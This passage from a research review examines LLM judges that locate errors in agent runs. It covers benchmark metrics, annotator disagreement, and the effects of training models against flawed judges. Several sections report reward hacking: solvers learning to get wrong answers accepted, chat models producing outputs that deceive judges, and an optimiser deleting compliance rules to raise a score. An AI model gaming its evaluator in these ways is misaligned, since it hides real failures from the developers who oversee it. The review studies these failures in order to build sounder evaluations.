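In AFTraj, a judge receives a run one turn at a time and must raise an alarm when the first error appears. Xu and Gao tested judges on 163 failed runs. They compared general models with a word-count classifier that uses only the current turn, and with a "probe", a simple classifier that uses Qwen3-8B's internal state.

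| Judge | Natural errors (55) | Injected errors (108) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Word-count classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |

The word-count classifier and GPT-4.1 each get 82 runs right, but only 36 of these are the same runs. They tie because about two-thirds of the test errors are injected. If injected and non-injected errors counted equally, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8 points. The probe's first place also depends on this mix, since DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it if injected errors made up less than 63% of the test.

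Part of the difference may come from the type of task, because every coding failure in the test is injected, while most failures on general agent tasks are natural. Among the 68 failures on general agent tasks alone, the word-count classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and an advantage that small could be chance.

A further experiment on 468 failures from agent tasks gives better evidence that injected errors have recognisable wording. A classifier that used a turn's words found 64.2% of the injected errors, while one that used only features such as the turn's position, length and speaker found 44.6%. The words gave no advantage on natural errors, where the first classifier found 58.1% and the second 63.1%.

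The 63.1% result is also a reason for caution about natural errors. A classifier can find most of them without reading what the agent wrote, so they too come with cues outside that text. Language models produced the labels, so some of the pattern may reflect which turns those models tend to blame.

### Aegis: blaming everyone

In Aegis, a judge has to identify which agents were at fault, and its answer can be partly right. One of the main metrics is *micro-F1*, F1 pooled over all conversations. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent in every conversation.

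| 600 conversations | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Blame everyone | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Under micro-F1, the rule's high recall makes up for its false alarms. Its recall is below 100% because some names in the labels don't match the agents' listed names. Correcting differences in capitals and spacing gives GPT-4.1 a 4.3-point lead on micro-F1, far smaller than its 19.5-point lead on exact sets.

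The strict metric has a weakness too, because it gives no credit to a judge that names only one of two agents at fault, even though that answer would help a developer. Reporting precision and recall alongside the exact-set score would distinguish that judge from one that names every agent.

### Do the lessons carry over to natural errors?

The Aegis and AFTraj teams also trained judges on their own data and tested them on Who&When, which contains natural errors labeled by people. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Aegis. Its micro-F1 for naming faulty agents rose from 35.8% to 76.5% on Aegis, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on Who&When. With longer training, results kept improving on Aegis but began to fall on Who&When after two passes through the data. Kong and colleagues concluded that the model was overfitting to the style of Aegis's synthetic errors.

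Zhang and colleagues report better transfer. Their 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on AFTraj's mixture of errors, scored 57.7% at locating errors in Who&When, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, those percentages fit 15 correct answers out of 26 for the trained judge and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, which suggests that each score covers only the runs in which the judge flagged an error. If so, the trained judge was right more often when it flagged an error, but it located no more errors than GPT-4.1.

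### Which step is the right answer?

So far the labels have counted as correct, but the location of an error can be a matter of definition. Suppose several agents write a report about a town:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | A search agent invents a population figure |
| 4 | Another agent puts the figure in a table |
| 5 | A checking agent, whose job is to verify facts, approves it |
| 8 | The report gives the town more people than the region around it |

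One careful annotator marks step 3, in line with AFTraj's rule of choosing the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. Taken literally, the rule could lead an annotator to mark a harmless first step, because an agent that sometimes succeeds might do so after any early change. The models that voted on AFTraj's natural errors therefore also had to confirm that the step contained a real mistake.

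A second careful annotator marks step 5, following the rule that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its benchmark of 220 failed runs.

A judge that reads forwards may not flag the error until step 8, where it becomes visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar medical case about a boy with type 1 diabetes. The reasoning includes an unsupported causal claim at step 2 and continues plausibly through steps 3 and 4. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A method that checked each step against the earlier ones identified step 5 as the error, but the label is step 2.

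Their own method also checks whether each step supports the next one, then rewrites the suspect steps to see which repair restores consistency. On medical reasoning with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for the forward method. However, it accepted fewer of the correct solutions (71.1% against 81.8%). On grade-school mathematics with the same model, the two methods located the same number of errors. The medical errors were injected too, so this test could contain cues like those in ALFAgent.

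People often disagree about where an error is, as Wu's annotators did about the exact boundaries of errors in prose. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Other marks may be mistakes, but the experts didn't review one another's work to check.

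In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person and a model each labelled 30 failed runs and gave the same answer for 15 of them. One found no mistake in 11 runs, and the other found none in seven. The study also tested some labels by continuing runs from different points. The chance of success didn't drop at five of the ten tested steps marked by the person, or at nine of the twelve marked by the model. That doesn't prove those labels wrong, because an agent can repair a real mistake. Such repairs also make Monte Carlo labels noisy in mathematics.

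### How to score a near miss

Exact matching gives no credit to a judge that blames step 5 when the label is step 3. A common remedy is to give partial credit by distance. Zhang and colleagues do this in training, where a judge that names step $\hat k$ when the label is $k^*$ earns

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat k-k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and step 3 as the label, blaming step 4 scores 0.61, step 5 scores 0.14, and step 8 scores almost nothing. Step 4 scores highest of the three even though the agent that formatted the table there did nothing wrong. The score depends on how close two steps are in the log, which may have little to do with how one caused the other.

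Allowing a margin of error can also reward guessing. In another set of 748 video-agent runs in Who&When Pro, every error is at the last or second-last step, so always choosing the last step would score 100% with a margin of one step. A margin doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-5.5 and o3 chose the same step in 21 of 57 runs, and allowing a difference of three steps raised the number of agreements only to 24.

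A better approach is to give credit for steps that people actually marked. The benchmark from In and colleagues ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, then scores the judge's ranking with a measure called nDCG:

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

In its simplest form, $g_i$ is the share of experts who marked the step that the judge ranks $i$th. If two experts mark step 3 and one marks step 5, a judge that names only step 3 scores 0.76. Naming only step 5 scores 0.38, and naming only step 4 scores 0. This scoring works reasonably well for the town report, but it still gives a judge credit for matching an expert's mistake. Where the difference matters, annotators could label both the step where an error began and the step where it became visible, and researchers could score the two separately.

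### What a sound test needs

A test of error location should include natural errors and report them separately from injected ones. Injected errors are still useful because researchers know where they are and can use them to test rare faults. *CatchBench* (2026) uses natural failures to test how well judges locate errors and injected ones to study particular kinds of fault.

The test should also hold out whole sources of error, such as one injection method or one agent system. Holding out tasks isn't enough, because a judge can still have seen the same kind of error in training. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges had never seen the test tasks, but they had seen errors from the same injection method. Variants of the same original run also need to be all in the training set or all in the test set, because errors injected after the same opening are not independent examples.

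Before trusting a high score, researchers should compare it with the score of a simple predictor that uses only position or the words of a single step. If the predictor does well, they can alter the cue it relies on without changing the error, then run the judge again. Neither check requires new human labels. Adding runs without errors would expose judges that report an error in every run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the GPT-6 judges flagged eight of ten successful runs, while the human annotator and the model annotator each flagged at most one.

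At least two people should label each run independently, using a written rule for whether to mark where an error starts, where an agent missed a chance to correct it, or where it becomes visible. Researchers should keep the individual labels as well as any agreed answer. The annotators also need to see the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, a developer can't reliably locate the failure from the recorded outputs alone.

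## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that misses local errors?

When a developer uses a judge's scores as a reward, the model's outputs shift towards whatever the judge overrates. An error found in 2% of a fixed test set can then end up in most of the model's answers.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model answers history questions in two ways. Its plain answers are correct, while its detailed answers read better but each contain a wrong date. People accept the plain answers and reject the detailed ones. The judge can't detect wrong dates and gives higher scores for detail, so it scores the detailed answers 0.9 and the plain ones 0.8.

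Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods for language models, shifts probability between answers. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\bar r$ the average reward of the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no direct effect on the others, the raw score $z_y$ behind the answer's probability changes at the rate

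$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An answer that scores above average becomes more likely, but slowly while it is rare. If 2% of answers are detailed at the start, the formula gives:

| Training time elapsed | Answers with a wrong date | Judge's average score | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.80 | 98% |
| 62% | 10% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 81% | 50% | 0.85 | 50% |
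| 100% | 90% | 0.89 | 10% |

The last column is for a judge that accepts every answer. Before training, that judge agrees with people 98% of the time, so it looks safe to use. Most of the damage happens quickly, late in training, while the average score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would think the model was improving.

Wrong dates become more common during training because they come with detail that the judge overrates. Failing to catch them isn't enough to cause this, since if the judge scored answers with and without wrong dates 0.8, training wouldn't favour either. The same would happen with a judge that penalised wrong dates, if the penalty were smaller than its bonus for detail.

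### Which of the judge's mistakes spread

Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a judge's isolated mistakes hardly spread, while mistakes about a recognisable kind of question spread widely. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

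One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After a model was trained against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had therefore memorised which wrong answers were rewarded on the training questions.

The result was very different when the mistakes had something in common. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts on only those twelve answers and kept the rest the same. When the grader accepted all twelve, the trained model declined to answer 5% of held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had known before training. When the grader rejected all twelve, the model declined 90%. In both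 cases, it said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of all test questions, so the overall rate would not have revealed the problem.

This experiment concerns judges that reject correct answers only a few words long, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a judge accepts a long answer with a local error. But it suggests that always missing wrong dates is more dangerous than missing the same number of errors at random. The style of an answer can also spread. Graders that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

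A single bad label can do more damage when a developer optimises a prompt instead of a model's weights, because an edit to the prompt affects every case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses. A bug had reversed one label, so the judge counted the correct flag as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task.

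### Higher scores without better mathematics

*Reward hacking* is when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Wang (2026) measured it in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using two small Qwen2.5 solvers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judge was given a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the final answer was right. The first two pairs of figures below compare results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps. The last pair covers wrong answers to training problems, before training and during steps 101–150.

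| Judge | Solver | Solver's accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
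| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Across all twelve pairings of judge and solver, average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any checkpoint. Wang also trained both solvers with a reward for the correct final answer. The larger solver gained 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller solver gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve. They seem to explain why it got so much worse in some pairings, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when it was rewarded for correct final answers.

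Within each family of models, solvers fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size predicted this poorly, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Being much larger than the solver didn't protect a judge either. The 3B Qwen judge was about six times the size of the 0.5B solver, and the 7B judge about five times the size of the 1.5B solver, yet the 3B judge's solver fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's own ability from that of its advantage over the solver.

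Some of the accepted answers contain the kind of local error that whole-answer judges miss. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solver works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this solution 0.82. But in a sample of 220 wrong-looking answers that the judges accepted, the first error was an arithmetic slip in only 54. In 127 it was a bad plan, such as a missing operation, so the study is more about missed errors in general than about slips in otherwise sound work.

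Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models judge their own answers and trained them on those verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of GSM8K answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, who all had to agree to accept an answer, also accepted more of the wrong answers after training (55%, up from 44%).

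Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This matters because the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a\,m \le 1-a$$

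When the model could reason normally, it began at about 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. But high accuracy at the start doesn't guarantee a small gap, because $a$ can fall. It fell from 33% to 2% with Wang's weakest judge, and in the history example it falls from 98% to 10%.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This works for problems with one short answer. Two good reports on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge can't simply write its own report and look for a match.

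Both studies used small prompted models as judges, without training them on human labels. They show that optimisation can find a judge's blind spots, but they don't show how quickly it would find the blind spots of a large judge trained on careful whole-answer labels.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained their judges on whole-answer scores from a model rather than people. A reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

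The team trained three chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. With the score-only judges, every chat model's reference scores eventually fell, while most of the training judges' scores reached the maximum of 9. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the main reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising.

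| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

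Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against the judge with the lowest agreement produced high reference scores. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on a fixed test set would therefore have picked the one that led to reward hacking.

However, the chat models earned their high reference scores partly with outputs that deceive judges, including the reference judge, so the rising scores don't show that the answers got better. Training on the reference judge's reasoning may have passed on some of its blind spots, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also didn't include human ratings or count local errors, so it is better evidence against relying on agreement figures than for using reasoning judges.

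### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Agreement figures can mislead in this way because a judge can reach the same verdict as people without noticing what they noticed. When a judge writes out its reasons, researchers can check for this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split people's written reasons for a preference into separate points. They asked each judge for a fixed number of reasons and had another model match these one-to-one with the human points. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match:

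$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{human points matched in comparison } k}{\text{human points in comparison } k}$$

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred response B. They criticized response A for leaving out the name, using hashtags and exceeding the limit, and B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, matched three of the four criticisms and noticed that some of A's advertisements were too long. o3-mini matched none. It praised B's emoji and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. A model trained against such a judge could learn to include that heading without keeping to the limit.

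Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Their unmatched reasons may still be valid, since a judge can notice a real fault that the annotator missed. The format also limits the score, because a judge restricted to five reasons can match at most five of seven human points.

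Training a judge on correct verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained one judge this way and another with a reward that multiplied the correctness of the verdict by how well the judge's reasons matched those humans gave.

| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general test | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
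| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |

During training, the judge trained only on verdicts and the judge also trained on reasons chose the right answer about equally often. But the verdict-only judge was rewarded as much for a vague reason, such as saying that one response is more detailed, as for finding the fault. On RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle errors and attractive formatting, the larger of two judges trained with reasons scored 87.1%, compared with 84.9% for its verdict-only counterpart. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores higher than both without written reasons, so a judge can also detect subtle errors without supervision of its reasons.

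*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often judges reach a correct preference with a faulty critique, one that is wrong or focuses on trivial points. The critique was faulty for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct preferences, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in solutions to MATH problems. The paper's explanation is that a judge can often guess the right preference, whereas few wrong derivations lead to the right number.

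The contrast with mathematics may be smaller than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the checking in both cases. When experts checked the solutions in ProcessBench, they found faulty steps in many that had the right answer, although a different set of models wrote those solutions.

Both studies then trained chat models against their judges. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, supervising the judge's reasons raised the chat model's score on creative writing from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the intervals overlap. In the natural-language feedback study, the chat model trained with the better-supervised judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four model judges, and its answers were shorter. Human ratings would be more convincing, because both results come from Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by models, and one of Liu and colleagues'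 deceptive chat models also did very well on it.

Written reasons are also close to local labels, since an annotator who writes that a response exceeds the word limit has identified the fault. They are expensive to collect, and in the feedback study only part of the data had them. Rewarding good critiques on that part and only correct verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding only correct verdicts throughout. Training a second model to predict the missing critique scores solved this problem.

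### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Shang and colleagues show that a judge's wrong score usually does little harm to training if it is below the average score of the model's current answers, because training generally makes such answers less likely anyway. For example, a judge might give 0.1 to an answer that deserves 0.3 when the average is 0.6. The exception is an answer that deserves the highest score, which training would then make less likely.

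Errors on very rare answers also have little effect over a limited period of training. In the history example, if 0.1% of answers contained a wrong date at the start instead of 2%, the error would still eventually reach half of all answers, but it would take about 18 times as long.

Some reward errors even speed up training. In one simulation, the best answer deserved a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common answer 0.8, and all others −1. With these correct rewards, the model moved towards the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the model went straight to the best one. A mostly correct answer with one false sentence could have the same effect as the mediocre answer. A judge that rejected it outright would be too harsh, but could still help the model learn to write fully correct answers if the model already writes some.

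Shang and colleagues tested a related idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both taught it both. With other pairs of instructions, half credit worked well, and in some cases it worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

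The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple model and exact calculations of each update. To see whether the ideas help in practice, the researchers trained four language models against 13 reward models. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the benefits of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those benefits stayed below 0.4. Developers can't yet calculate from a test set which of a judge's mistakes they can safely ignore.

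### Rewarding steps as well as answers

Rewarding each step might seem to be the obvious remedy, but a model can also produce good steps that don't form a good argument. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. A program compared each of its steps with the calculations in a reference solution, and the total reward was

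$$R = \lambda R_{\text{steps}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of steps that match and $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The team measured accuracy on 1,319 problems, but checked whether the reasoning was logically sound on only 45.

| Reward | Correct final answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
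| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The model rewarded only for individual steps got the most answers right, but its reasoning was the least sound. It wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. The reward checked each calculation separately, so it could miss a contradiction between two of them, much as claim-by-claim judges miss events in the wrong order. When training also included a small reward for the final answer, the reasoning was far more coherent and accuracy was less than three points lower.

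Mixing rewards didn't always help. With 10% of the weight on steps, the model did worse than with no step reward. The result for sound reasoning is also uncertain, since 60% is 27 of 45 problems and the untrained model got about 25. Palandye and colleagues ran each version once, so another run might rank the versions differently.

Wu and colleagues also combined local rewards with one for the whole answer when training on long answers, and this reduced factual errors. But their local rewards came from trained judges, which a model can learn to fool. The GSM8K program compared steps with a known solution, and most prose has no known solution to compare against.
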